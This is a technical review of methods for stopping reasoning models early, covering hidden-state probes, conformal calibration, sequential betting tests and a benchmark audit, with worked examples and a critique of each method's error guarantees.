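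The token and beam methods use only the model's probabilities, so they need no external validator. The variable beam method also acts during generation, but only to drop sequences that have become improbable. The rest continue until the model writes its end marker or reaches a length limit, even if the result was settled long before.

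## Stopping a reasoning model with a probe on its hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the numbers each layer produces for every token. It estimates something about the text so far, such as whether the model could already give its final answer. It is fast enough to replace a second language model as the scorer during generation.

### Reasoning as a graph that stops growing

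Wu and colleagues represent a reasoning trace as a graph that starts at the question. Each node is a thought, with arrows to the thoughts that follow from it, and two wordings of the same idea share a node. At each step, the model either adds a node or revisits existing ones, for example by rechecking a calculation. Once it only revisits nodes, further text adds no new thoughts and the model can stop.

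Their example is to count the fractions between 0 and 1, in lowest terms, whose numerator and denominator multiply to 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). This number has eight distinct prime factors. Each prime must go entirely to the numerator or entirely to the denominator, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possibilities. Only half of these fractions are below 1, so the answer is 128. A model that stops at 256 gets the question wrong, but once it reaches 128, any further reasoning only checks its work.

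Ideally, the graph would contain a path to the right answer when the model stops. No stopping rule can promise this, because the model may never find such a path. Wu and colleagues therefore aim for a graph that is already the same as it would be at full length. With α as the tolerated risk and δ as the chance of an unlucky calibration set, the goal is

Pr(E[1{G_t ≠ G_T}] ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where G_t is the graph at the stopping point and G_T the graph at full length. Nobody can observe these graphs directly, so the method has to estimate from the hidden states whether the graph is still growing.

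### Three probes

The method divides the trace into steps at blank lines, using sections that contain the word "wait" or "but". For each step, it averages the last-layer hidden states of all the tokens and compresses the result to 256 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. A linear probe then computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it to a probability. Wu and colleagues train three kinds of probe:

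- **Correctness:** the probability that the model would answer correctly if it had to stop now.
- **Consistency:** the probability that its answer now would match its answer at full length.
- **Novelty:** the probability that the step attempts an answer, multiplied by the probability that it adds nothing new. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.72.

The system averages the score over ten steps and stops when the average reaches a threshold.

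In one test question, the model had to find the remainder when the 1,994th term of a sequence is divided by 1,000. It first reached the right answer, 63, at step 38 of 48. The consistency score rose from 0.34 at step 37 to 0.72, fell to 0.48 while the model's text expressed doubt, and jumped to 0.99 when it returned to 63 at step 41. These must be the scores before averaging, because a ten-step average can't change by more than 0.1 from one step to the next.

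Averaging prevents a single high score from ending the trace, but it delays the stop. If steps 32 to 37 all scored about 0.3, the average at step 41 would be only 0.46.

### Setting the threshold

Learn then Test sets the threshold, using fixed-sequence testing that starts at the most cautious threshold and works downwards. A threshold is valid if the test rejects the hypothesis that its risk is excessive. The numbered procedure in Wu and colleagues' paper states this correctly, but elsewhere they write that the valid thresholds are those for which the test fails to reject that hypothesis.

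Their formula uses a single number as both the tolerated risk and the significance level. Setting it to 10% guarantees a risk of at most 10% with 90% confidence, while setting it to 30% guarantees a risk of at most 30% with 70% confidence. Raising the number therefore allows more risk and also lowers the confidence that the risk stays within the limit.

### How many tokens the probes saved

The main experiment used s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 difficult mathematics and science questions with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Wu and colleagues trained the probes on 500 questions, set thresholds on 450 and tested on 50. They did this for QwQ 32B and for versions of Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

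The probes cut thinking tokens by more than half, and up to 60%, for all three models with little loss of accuracy. The consistency and novelty probes had error rates close to the stated levels when those levels were below 10%, but the correctness probe was overconfident.

With 50 test questions and a true error rate of 10%, the measured error rate has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the experiment is better evidence for large savings than for precise error control. Wu and colleagues also split the questions in dataset order instead of at random, which preserves exchangeability only if that order carries no information.

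They then applied the Qwen probes, unchanged, to three other benchmarks: competition problems from AIME 2024 and MATH-500, and graduate-level multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond. The savings fell to at most 20%. The probes did better than a fixed token limit on AIME and GPQA, and about as well on MATH-500. On GPQA, the consistency probe mostly shortened traces that were long or that led to a wrong answer even at full length. Some of the savings therefore came from stopping sooner on questions the model would have failed anyway.

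The probes had also overfitted their 500 training questions. The consistency probes ranked a step with the final answer above one without it 92% to 95% of the time on those questions, but only 70% to 79% of the time on the calibration questions. As with weak claim scores, the guarantee still holds, but the threshold has to be stricter, so the method saves fewer tokens.

### Agreement with the full-length answer is not correctness

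The consistency probe uses the full-length answer as its standard, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly at full length, and stopping early changes 10% of its answers. Its accuracy could then be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The guarantee limits only how often early stopping changes the answer, so users must measure accuracy separately.

This weaker target has two advantages. It doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, so a company could calibrate on its users' questions. It also always has a safe setting, since a model that never stops early agrees with its full-length answer.

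Correctness has no such setting. If the model fails 40% of questions at full length, no threshold can be relied on to bring the error rate down to 10%. Wu and colleagues cite this problem to explain why their correctness probe was overconfident. Its calibration set contained only questions the model could eventually answer, while the test set also contained questions it could not, so the two sets were not exchangeable.

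### What the stated risk measures

One would expect the risk to be the share of traces that stop with the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues define it differently. If f is the consistency probe's score, the loss is

R = 1 − f if the answer matches the full-length one, and R = f if it does not.

This measures the probe's expected error, which can be higher or lower than the rate of wrong stops. If 5% of stops are wrong and every stop has a score of 0.9, the risk is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%, so the method would reject this threshold at a 10% limit. If 15% of stops are wrong and score 0.6, while the correct stops all score 1.0, the risk is only 0.15 × 0.6 = 9%, which is within the limit.

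The risk still bounds the rate of wrong stops. Each wrong stop has a score of at least the threshold λ, so it adds at least λ to the total loss. The rate of wrong stops is therefore at most the risk divided by λ. With a risk of 10% and a threshold of 0.6, the bound is 17%.

Wu and colleagues also use the binomial p-value, which is meant for yes-or-no errors, on a loss that varies by degree.

*Online Reasoning Calibration* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper whose authors include all four from thought calibration, fixes both problems. It sets the loss to 1 if the trace stops with a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and evaluates that loss once per trace, at the step where the rule stops.

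Their error rate still leaves out some failures, because they exclude problems that the model never solves and count every step after the first correct attempt as correct. A model that finds the right answer, abandons it and then stops with a wrong one would count as a success. If the model never solves 30% of problems and the error rate on the rest is 10%, the user sees wrong answers to 37% of all questions.

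### The external validator moves offline

Wu and colleagues' own method still relies on another language model, but only before deployment. Qwen 3 32B grades each forced answer against the reference solution, compares it with the full-length answer, and marks which steps attempt an answer and which add anything new.

This removes the delay, but the labels can still be wrong. Qwen's labels also define the errors in the calibration set, so the consistency probe's guarantee applies to answers that Qwen labels as the same. As with factuality labels, the harmful mistake is accepting a different answer as the same, not treating 0.5 and 1/2 as different.

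Comparing two final answers is much easier than deciding whether a claim in a biography is true, so these labels are probably more reliable than those for factuality filters. Judging novelty is harder, because the labeller has to consider all the earlier steps. Wu and colleagues therefore calibrate the novelty probe on the consistency labels, so its guarantee is also about agreement with the full-length answer.

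### The same threshold on new questions

Zhou and colleagues retested the original kind of probe on a larger scale. They combined problems from three sources, trained on 3,000, calibrated on 1,000 and tested on another 1,000. They then applied the same probes and thresholds to other benchmarks. With a target error rate of 10% and Qwen2.5-32B, the results were:

| Test questions | Correctness probe: errors | Steps saved | Consistency probe: errors | Steps saved |
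|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as calibration | 10.5% | 38% | 9.8% | 35% |
| MATH-500 | 0.8% | 25% | 0.4% | 24% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.0% | 16% | 3.3% | 12% |
| GPQA Diamond | 27.0% | 64% | 32.8% | 60% |

On questions from the same sources, the error rates were close to the target. On MATH-500, the threshold was far too strict and gave up savings that the target would have allowed. On GPQA, it was far too lenient. About three in ten stops came before the model had settled on its answer, so the large saving there is a warning sign.

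The two papers use different measures, so this result may not contradict the earlier finding that the consistency probe met its guarantee on new benchmarks. Wu and colleagues plotted accuracy as a share of full-length accuracy, so a wrong answer that becomes right cancels out a right one that becomes wrong, whereas Zhou and colleagues counted each premature stop.

Their remedy is a probe that changes while the model reasons. Each time the system decides to continue after a step, it adjusts the probe's weights slightly to lower the score the probe would give that step. In effect, the probe learns what this particular trace looks like before the answer is ready, so a later step must differ from the earlier ones to trigger a stop. Calibration uses the same updates, so the guarantee covers the changing probe.

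With correctness labels, the simplest version of this probe saved 48% of steps on familiar questions, up from 38%. A version that first compresses the hidden states saved 67% of steps on MATH-500, with an error rate of 2.1%. But on GPQA, the two versions still had error rates between 21% and 33%, depending on the labels. The new probe makes much better use of the allowed errors when a threshold is too strict, but it does not restore the guarantee when the questions change.

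These tests also replayed stored text. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the traces, and Qwen2.5-32B only processed them to supply hidden states, so the savings were not measured on Qwen's own reasoning.

### Checking at words of hesitation

*LYNX* (Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues, 2025) trains a probe without labels from another language model. The system checks whether to stop only when the reasoning model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively", since reasoning models often use these words when they move from one line of thought to another.

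To create training data, they let the model solve a problem in full, then cut the trace just before each of these cue words. At each cut, they make the model give its final answer and use fixed rules to compare it with the known solution. They label a cue safe if the answer is correct. The probe is a small neural network that combines the hidden states from two middle layers and the last layer to estimate the probability that a cue is safe.

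Akgül and colleagues train and calibrate one probe per model on problems from the MATH dataset, then use it unchanged elsewhere. They used 2,800 training and 1,400 calibration problems for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and half as many for the two larger models.

The user chooses a confidence level c. Calibration then works as follows, where p is the probe's estimate that a cue is safe:

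1. Take only the safe cues in the calibration set and compute 1 − p for each.
2. Set the threshold q so that a share c of these values lie at or below it.
3. During generation, stop at the first cue where 1 − p ≤ q.

Akgül and colleagues claim that, when the system stops, the answer is correct with probability at least c. This doesn't follow, because the calibration never looks at an unsafe cue. Suppose there are 1,000 cues, c is 90%, and the probe gives these results:

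| | System would stop | System would continue |
|---|---|---|
| 300 safe cues | 270 | 30 |
| 700 unsafe cues | 140 | 560 |

The system stops at about 90% of the safe cues, as the procedure guarantees. But 140 of the 410 stops, or 34%, are premature. The guarantee limits missed opportunities to stop, which waste tokens, but it doesn't limit premature stops.

### Two different rules in the same paper

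The examples and results in the LYNX paper don't match this procedure. In one example, the model has to work out how many bolts of fibre a robe takes. At the first cue, p is 0.84 and the "prediction set" contains both labels, 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, so the system continues. At the second cue, p is about 1.00 and the set contains only label 1, so the system stops after 258 tokens instead of 1,105.

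Under the written rule, the system should have stopped at the first cue, because label 1 is in the set exactly when 1 − p ≤ q. The pseudocode in the appendix repeats the written rule, so it doesn't resolve the conflict.

The results suggest that the experiments used the rule from the example. Under the written rule, a higher c raises q and makes the system stop more readily, but in the experiments a higher c made it stop later. With QwQ-32B on AIME 2024, the system saved 41% of tokens at c = 0.70 but only 12% at c = 0.97.

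Stopping only when the set is {1} makes more sense, because the system must first rule out that the cue is unsafe. What this guarantees depends on how one calibrates the test for label 0, for which Akgül and colleagues give no formula. There are two natural choices:

- **Calibrate on unsafe cues only.** The system then stops at no more than a share 1 − c of unsafe cues.
- **Calibrate on all cues together.** The set then omits the true label for at most a share 1 − c of all cues, so unsafe cues that trigger a stop are at most that share of all cues.

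Neither choice limits the share of stops that are premature. If 700 of 1,000 cues are unsafe and the system stops at 10% of them, it makes 70 premature stops. If it also stops at 200 safe cues, 70 of its 270 stops, or 26%, are premature.

Both limits also apply only to a single cue drawn from complete traces, and a trace can contain dozens of cues. In another of the paper's examples, the system stopped correctly at the 24th cue, after 23 chances to stop too soon. When a system repeats a check along a trace, a low error rate per check puts no useful limit on the error rate per trace. Neither rule therefore gives LYNX a guarantee for the answer the user receives. LYNX could get one by calibrating on whole traces, as Zhou and colleagues do.

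### What LYNX saves and what it loses

The probe may still be useful without a valid guarantee. For QwQ-32B at c = 0.95, with the randomness of sampling turned off, Akgül and colleagues report:

| Benchmark | Accuracy at full length | Accuracy with LYNX | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.2% | 93.7% | 26% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 90.8% | 22% |
| AMC 2023 | 90.0% | 82.5% | 26% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 63.3% | 19% |
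| CommonsenseQA | 84.6% | 84.9% | 25% |

The model lost almost no accuracy on MATH-500, which resembles the calibration data, or on CommonsenseQA, whose everyday questions do not. It lost more on the two competition sets, AIME and AMC, but these have only 30 and 40 problems, so the losses amount to two and three problems. With sampling turned on, AIME accuracy stayed at 60% while the system saved a third of the tokens. Lower confidence levels clearly reduced accuracy, and at c = 0.70 AIME accuracy fell to 47% with sampling off.

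The largest gains in accuracy came from models that did badly at full length. With sampling off, LYNX raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 68.0% to 76.2% and used 35% fewer tokens. (The abstract reports a gain of up to 12 points, but 12% is the relative increase.) With sampling on, the same model's accuracy fell from 81.8% at full length to 80.0% with LYNX.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained even more on GSM8K, from 65.0% to 85.5%, because without early stopping it often reached its 13,000-token limit before giving an answer. A simpler rule that forces an answer shortly before the limit might produce some of the same gain.

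### A learned rule without a guarantee

*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) does not use calibration. Its probe predicts at every token whether the model has already derived its final answer. The probe consists of a further-trained copy of the model's last layer and a small classifier. The system stops when most of the last ten predictions exceed a fixed threshold of 0.7.

To produce the training labels, another language model, from the Qwen3 family, reads each complete trace, finds the final answer and locates the first place where the reasoning arrives at it. A text search would not be enough, because a number such as 42 can appear many times before the reasoning model derives it as the answer. Nagle and colleagues checked 30 of these positions by hand and found one mistake.

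Generating and labelling about 110,000 traces for one model took roughly 1,400 GPU-hours, and the labeller failed on a quarter of the traces, mostly longer ones. As with thought calibration, the external validator runs before deployment.

Nagle and colleagues also retrained the probes of Wu and colleagues on s1K and compared both methods on new benchmarks. The results for Qwen3-8B on two of them were:

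| Method | MATH-500 accuracy | Trace length | AIME 2025 accuracy | Trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 91.1% | 100% | 74.4% | 100% |
| Thought calibration, correctness | 90.1% | 94% | 65.8% | 82% |
| Thought calibration, consistency | 88.2% | 72% | 43.1% | 55% |
| TERMINATOR | 90.7% | 45% | 69.4% | 71% |

TERMINATOR gave shorter traces and higher accuracy than the correctness probe on both benchmarks. It shortened traces by 14% to 55% on average across all four models and four benchmarks. In a speed test on MATH-500 problems, it cut the average time per problem with Qwen3-8B from 33 to 14 seconds, including the time spent running the probe. However, TERMINATOR was trained on far more data than the linear probes, including mathematics competition problems, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether calibration itself reduces accuracy.

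In this test, the consistency probe lost much more accuracy than the correctness probe, the reverse of what Wu and colleagues found. It also stopped much earlier, so the results don't show which probe is better at equal savings. A threshold can also transfer very badly. With Qwen3-8B, the tolerance was 25%, but accuracy on AIME fell by 31 percentage points, so at least 31% of the answers changed. With the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 model, the tolerance was 2.5%, but accuracy fell from 88.1% to 9.4%.

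Nagle and colleagues give this dependence on representative data as a reason not to calibrate, since a system often doesn't know in advance what kind of question it will receive. But their uncalibrated probe also depends on representative data. When they trained it only on coding problems and tested it on GPQA, it kept 96% of the trace, so it saved almost nothing. TERMINATOR also comes with no stated error rate, even for familiar questions, so a user can discover the five-point loss on AIME only by testing.

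The two approaches can be combined, because a conformal method works with any score. One could keep the TERMINATOR probe and choose its threshold with Learn then Test, using questions like those the system will receive. The better probe should then save more tokens at the same error rate.

### Who can use a probe

All these methods need access to the model's hidden states. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has this access, but customers who use a company's model over the internet normally receive only text, so the company would have to install the probe.

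Each model also needs its own probe, because hidden states differ between models. Nagle and colleagues don't expect their probe to work on another model family without further training. A company that replaces its model therefore has to train a new probe and recalibrate. LYNX also requires the model to express hesitation in particular cue words, because it has no opportunity to stop a model that never writes them.

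## Bounding the error of a stopping rule over the whole reasoning trace

Small risks of error add up when a system checks a trace dozens of times, so a useful error rate has to cover the whole trace. One way to get this rate is to run the complete stopping rule on labelled questions and count its mistakes. Another is to use a statistical test whose error rate holds no matter how often the system checks the result. Most of these methods need only the model's text and token probabilities, not its hidden states.

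### One threshold for stopping and one for giving up

*Conformal Thinking* calibrates a stopping rule with two thresholds. After each paragraph of the trace, the system makes the model give a provisional answer and measures its confidence in that answer. If the confidence reaches the upper threshold, the system returns the answer. On problems the model can't solve, its confidence may never get that high, and without another way to stop, the model would reason until it ran out of tokens. The lower threshold lets the system give up on such problems.

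The paper's lower threshold rises as the trace gets longer, so the model has to become more confident to keep generating. If the threshold is 0.1 after 2,000 tokens and 0.5 after 8,000, a confidence of 0.3 is enough at 2,000 tokens but not at 8,000. A constant lower threshold would stop generation only when confidence falls.

At the upper threshold, the loss is 1 if the system stops with a wrong answer, even if the model would also have been wrong at full length, and 0 otherwise. When the system gives up at the lower threshold, the loss is the share of remaining checkpoints at which the model's answer would have been correct. If ten checkpoints remain and the model would have been right at the last four, the loss is 0.4.

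A limit on this second loss is weaker than it looks. If the system gives up on a problem that the model would have solved only at the last of the ten checkpoints, the loss is just 0.1, even though the user misses a correct answer. If every problem were like this, a 5% limit would allow the system to give up on half of them.

To choose a threshold, the paper takes the average loss on n validation questions, adds a safety margin, and requires the total to stay within the target. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

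√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where 1 − δ is the desired confidence. If several thresholds pass, the procedure picks the one that wastes the fewest reasoning steps.

The main experiment uses 50 validation questions, which gives a margin of 17 percentage points at 95% confidence. No threshold can meet a 10% target with that margin, even if it makes no mistakes. A 5% target would need at least 600 questions, compared with 59 for the binomial test in Learn then Test. The margin is valid only for a single candidate fixed in advance. Correcting for a choice among four signals would raise it to 21 points, but the paper mentions this correction and does not apply it. The method also assumes that the average loss moves in one direction as the threshold changes, which may not hold for models that abandon correct answers.

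In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B worked on 1,011 AIME problems. Across 40 random splits, the error stayed below the target for each signal when the margin was included, but exceeded it in many splits without the margin. This is expected given the margin's size. The lower threshold became less reliable when the validation traces were shorter than the test traces, because its schedule depends on trace length.

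The paper reports token savings only as curves. When three quarters of the problems were solvable, the upper threshold provided most of the savings. When half or fewer were solvable, many traces never reached the upper threshold, and adding the lower threshold saved tokens at similar accuracy.

### Charging for provisional answers

Provisional answers take tokens, and some systems also pay to read the trace again each time. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* counts both costs. In one of its examples, Qwen3-32B has to work out someone's age ten years from now, which is 109. The full trace has 1,060 tokens, and the provisional answers change as follows:

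| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

A rule that requires a provisional answer at every checkpoint and stops at 768 tokens of reasoning uses 796 tokens in total, including 28 for the six provisional answers. Full reasoning plus the answer uses 1,065.

This calculation assumes that the system stores what the model has already processed. Through a commercial interface without such storage, the user must resend the trace for every provisional answer and every continuation, which adds up to 3,328 input tokens here, not counting the question. If an input token costs a quarter as much as an output token, stopping early costs the equivalent of 1,628 output tokens, more than full reasoning. With a fixed limit of 512 tokens, the user requests an answer only once, and the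 total cost is equivalent to 645 output tokens.

The paper compares fixed limits of this kind with a learned rule, a small classifier that predicts at up to 14 checkpoints whether stopping is safe. The classifier uses eight features, including the probability of the provisional answer, how often that answer has come up, and how often the model writes words such as "wait". Stopping counts as safe if the provisional answer is correct or if the model would have been wrong at full length anyway.

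The certified risk is the share of all questions the model gets wrong because of an unsafe stop. Unlike the loss for confident stops in *Conformal Thinking*, it excludes questions the model always fails, so full reasoning is always a valid fallback. Learn then Test checks the fixed limits and the learned rule's thresholds as separate groups, each group at half the significance level and in order from most to least cautious. The system then uses the certified candidate that needs the least computation.

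### When a learned rule beats a fixed limit

The experiments covered 15 combinations of four open models and five benchmarks. With a 5% limit on lost questions and 95% confidence, the average share of lost questions was at most 3.6% in every combination. For Qwen3-32B, with no charge for rereading, the rules saved these shares of tokens:

| Benchmark | Fixed limit | Learned rule | Cheapest certified candidate |
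|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34% | 51% | 50% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 18% | 29% | 26% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 33% | 19% | 33% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 5% | 19% | 8% |

Across all 15 combinations, the fixed limit saved 20.5% on average, the learned rule 22.7%, and the certified candidate that used the least compute 23.7%. The learned rule saved only slightly more than the fixed limit on average, but it saved much more in some combinations and much less in others.

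Fixed limits did well on MMLU-Pro because the models failed 18% to 41% of its questions even at full length. Stopping early on those questions saves tokens and can't lose a correct answer. On GPQA Diamond, the models also failed many questions, but some correct answers settled only after 6,000 to 7,500 tokens. A single limit has to be long enough for these late answers, while the learned rule can stop other traces sooner. The combined procedure did poorly there because it had only 99 calibration questions, and at half the significance level a candidate had to make no mistakes on them.

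Rules based on a single signal, such as confidence or agreement between answers, did worse. When the paper certified four of them together, they saved less than a fixed token limit in 13 of 15 combinations. As with claim filters, a few confident mistakes force a very cautious threshold. Early-stopping studies that compare their rule only with full reasoning can therefore report savings that a fixed token limit would also provide.

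The choice of statistical test matters just as much. Replacing the binomial test with Hoeffding's inequality cut the learned rule's average saving from 22.7% to 0.9%. *Conformal Thinking* uses that inequality, so it probably loses large savings at strict targets.

The price of rereading can also reverse the ranking. On mathematics with the Qwen3 models, the learned rule with 14 checkpoints lost its advantage once the price of an input token reached between 2.6% and 7.9% of the price of an output token. At 25%, the rule saved nothing for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K or MMLU-Pro. Using fewer checkpoints makes the rule cheaper to run but gives it fewer chances to stop. Rereading affected speed much less. On the researchers' own hardware, response times fell roughly in proportion to the tokens generated, even when the system stored nothing between checks.

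Neither kind of rule transfers safely to new tasks. The paper tested 44 transfers between benchmarks, keeping the model the same. Both kinds of rule exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of the 44 cases. In the worst cases, the rule with a fixed limit lost 51% of questions and the learned rule lost 45%. Most failures came from moving to a task with longer traces. After recalibration on the new task, the average risk was below the 5% limit in all 44 cases.

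### Recognising questions that have no answer

*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* limits a different error, that of halting the reasoning on a question that has an answer. Its rules try to detect questions that nobody can answer, such as a word problem with a number missing, on which models can waste a lot of reasoning. Halting on an answerable question counts as an error whether or not the model would have answered it correctly. Calibration therefore needs only traces from answerable questions, and nobody has to anticipate how users' questions might be faulty.

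The main rules look for 102 phrases of uncertainty, such as "impossible to determine". After every 250 tokens, one rule measures the density of these phrases, which is the number found so far divided by the number of tokens so far. Calibration works as in the earlier example, but uses the highest density in each trace instead of the highest confidence, so the chance of a false alarm anywhere in a new trace is at most α.

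The other rule tests whether the phrases come unusually fast. If the gaps between them average μ tokens with a standard deviation of σ, and N phrases have appeared after t tokens, it computes

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³).

Suppose μ and σ are both 200. The expected number of phrases after 1,000 tokens is five, and finding 12 gives Z = 3.1. The limit is about 2.5 for eight checks and a total false alarm rate of 5%, so the system stops. The 5% guarantee is only approximate because the formula treats the gaps as independent. The correction for repeated checks also uses the median length of the calibration traces, so traces longer than the median get more checks than it allows for.

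The paper calibrated the rules on GSM8K and tested them with 12 models. Each cell gives the share of answerable questions halted by mistake, then the share of faulty questions detected:

| Test questions | Length limit | Phrase density | Phrase timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC (based on GSM8K) | 4.5%, 32% | 5.4%, 71% | 3.8%, 70% |
| UMWP | 0.6%, 9% | 5.5%, 49% | 2.9%, 47% |
| MiP | 20.7%, 62% | 3.2%, 73% | 1.1%, 71% |
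| MMLU (mathematics) | 12.9%, 40% | 2.6%, 75% | 0.8%, 66% |

The length limit failed on MiP and MMLU, where even answerable questions lead to long traces. The phrase rules did much better, although no guarantee covers the last three rows. These rules saved between 38% and 70% of tokens on faulty questions. A linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-14B, with a threshold set on the same kind of data, halted about 40% of answerable questions on both MiP and MMLU, compared with about 6% for the density rule on the same model.

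Like the length limit, the phrase rules save little on ordinary questions, because they rarely stop them.

### Testing by betting

Calibrating the whole rule requires labelled questions and a fixed checking schedule. A sequential test instead measures the evidence against a hypothesis by how much money a gambler would make betting against it. The gambler starts with wealth 1 and can never owe money. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so a large gain is evidence against it.

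Let φₜ be the evidence at check t, a number between −1 and 1, and let λₜ be the fraction of wealth the gambler stakes before seeing it. The wealth is then

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜφₜ), with E₀ = 1.

If φₜ averages zero or less given everything seen so far, the gambler can't expect the wealth to grow. A process with this property is a supermartingale. More generally, an e-process is any non-negative record of evidence whose expected value under the hypothesis is at most 1 no matter when we stop.

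Ville's inequality limits how often such a process can get large:

Pr(Eₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler quits as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. The expected wealth is still at most 1, because choosing when to quit can't make an unfavourable game profitable. The expected wealth is also at least 1/α times the probability of reaching 1/α, so that probability can't exceed α.

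Here are five made-up checks with α = 20%, which sets the limit at 5. The gambler stakes 80% of the wealth each time:

| Check | Evidence φ | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.6 | 2.24 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.8 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.8 | 3.23 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.8 | 5.81 |

The wealth passes 5 at the fifth check, so the test rejects the hypothesis. If the hypothesis were true, the wealth would reach 5 in at most 20% of traces, no matter how many times the system checked.

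### What the calibration-free method tests

Lee and colleagues use two such tests to stop reasoning without any calibration data. Both use the same signal, usually the number of identical provisional answers in a row, divided by eight and capped at 1. One test measures the evidence for returning the current answer, and its φ is the amount by which the signal exceeds its own slow-moving average. The other measures the evidence for giving up, and its φ is 1 when the signal falls and −1 when it rises. The stake adapts to earlier results but never exceeds half the wealth, so reaching the limit for α = 10% takes at least six winning bets.

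The guarantee depends on the hypothesis being tested, which for returning an answer is that the signal doesn't tend to exceed its slow average, not that the current answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer is −50, but a model settles on 50 and repeats it at eight checks. The signal rises to 1, the slow average lags behind, and the wealth grows. The test can then correctly reject its hypothesis, and the system will return the wrong answer.

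Lee and colleagues assume the supermartingale condition, but their measurements show that real traces violate it. For slowly rising signals, they prove a looser bound of α × c, where c is an upper limit on the expected final wealth. Under the original hypothesis, c would be 1. For the test that returns answers, their estimates of c range from 158 to 1,118 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Even at α = 1%, the bound is therefore at least 1.58, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

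The actual error rates were well above α. At α = 10%, the system stopped an average of 26% of all traces at a wrong answer when they would have ended with a correct one, with a range of 16% to 41% across the 12 combinations. At α = 1%, the average was 13.5%. A smaller α reduces errors, but the user can't predict the error rate from α alone. To lose at most 5% of answers, a user would have to find a suitable α by testing on labelled questions, which is a form of calibration. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the signal and recommend a further calibration step where the error rate matters.

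As a practical rule, the method compared well with *Conformal Thinking*. With both limited to half the tokens of full reasoning, it reached 57% accuracy and the best version of *Conformal Thinking* reached 44%, or 55% without the option to give up. Both were well below the 73% accuracy of full reasoning. *Conformal Thinking* also had only 50 validation questions, which made its margin very wide. Asking for a provisional answer after every paragraph adds 45% to 85% to the tokens of a full trace.

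### A hypothesis about the outcome

A sequential test can provide evidence about success if its hypothesis is about success. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses such a test to monitor AI agents during multi-step tasks. A verifier model scores the agent's progress, and the test compares how likely those scores are on successful and unsuccessful runs. A false alarm means flagging a run that would have succeeded.

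Suppose the verifier gives a low score at 20% of steps on successful runs and 60% on unsuccessful ones, independently at each step. A low score multiplies the evidence of failure by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a high score multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. On a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence is an e-process and Ville's inequality applies. If the evidence starts at 1, three low scores in a row bring it to 27, above the limit of 20 for α = 5%.

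The test estimates these probabilities from examples of both kinds of run, and errors in the estimates can invalidate the guarantee. If low scores actually occur at 30% of steps on successful runs, the average multiplier is 1.25, and after ten steps the expected evidence on a successful run is 9.3 instead of 1. *E-valuator* therefore adds a procedure that controls the false alarm rate, with a stated confidence, when the probabilities are only estimates. Real scores also depend on one another, so the method estimates the joint probability of all the scores so far. Sadhuka and colleagues note that assuming independence would allow an exact e-process, but that is a strong assumption for an agent whose steps build on each other.

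The limit on false alarms doesn't cover failing runs that the test misses, for instance because the verifier can't recognise the mistake.

### Ten methods under the same conditions

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published an audit of ten early-stopping methods on five open models and eight benchmarks. The audit ran all the methods on the same stored traces and included provisional answers in the token counts. Only thought calibration ran with a calibrated error limit. The audit used the phrase-density rule with a fixed threshold and did not include *Conformal Thinking*, the cost-based procedure or the betting method.

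As a reference, it picked for each question the smallest of 12 token limits that gave a correct answer. An efficiency score from 0 to 1 then compared how many tokens a method and the reference needed to reach a range of accuracy levels. These are results from the five mathematics and science benchmarks, including DEER, which stops when the model is confident in a provisional answer, and EntroCut, which uses the entropy of the model's predictions:

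| Method | gpt-oss-20b: accuracy | Efficiency | Qwen3.5-4B: accuracy | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 82% | – | 80% | – |
| No reasoning | 38% | – | 47% | – |
| Phrase density, fixed threshold | 82% | 0.19 | 80% | 0.15 |
| DEER | 77% | 0.38 | 69% | 0.22 |
| EntroCut | 77% | 0.38 | 70% | 0.27 |
| Thought calibration | 66% | 0.22 | 31% | 0.02 |
| TERMINATOR | 45% | 0.09 | 57% | 0.08 |

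No method was best throughout. The phrase-density rule kept accuracy close to that of full reasoning but saved few tokens, as expected of a rule meant for faulty questions. DEER and EntroCut saved more tokens but lost accuracy.

Thought calibration had a risk tolerance of 5%, but its accuracy on these benchmarks fell by 11 to 49 percentage points across the five models. The audit had retrained the method's probes on MATH and older AIME problems and applied them to other material, including science questions. The tolerance was therefore not guaranteed to hold for much of the audit, as in the earlier tests on new questions.

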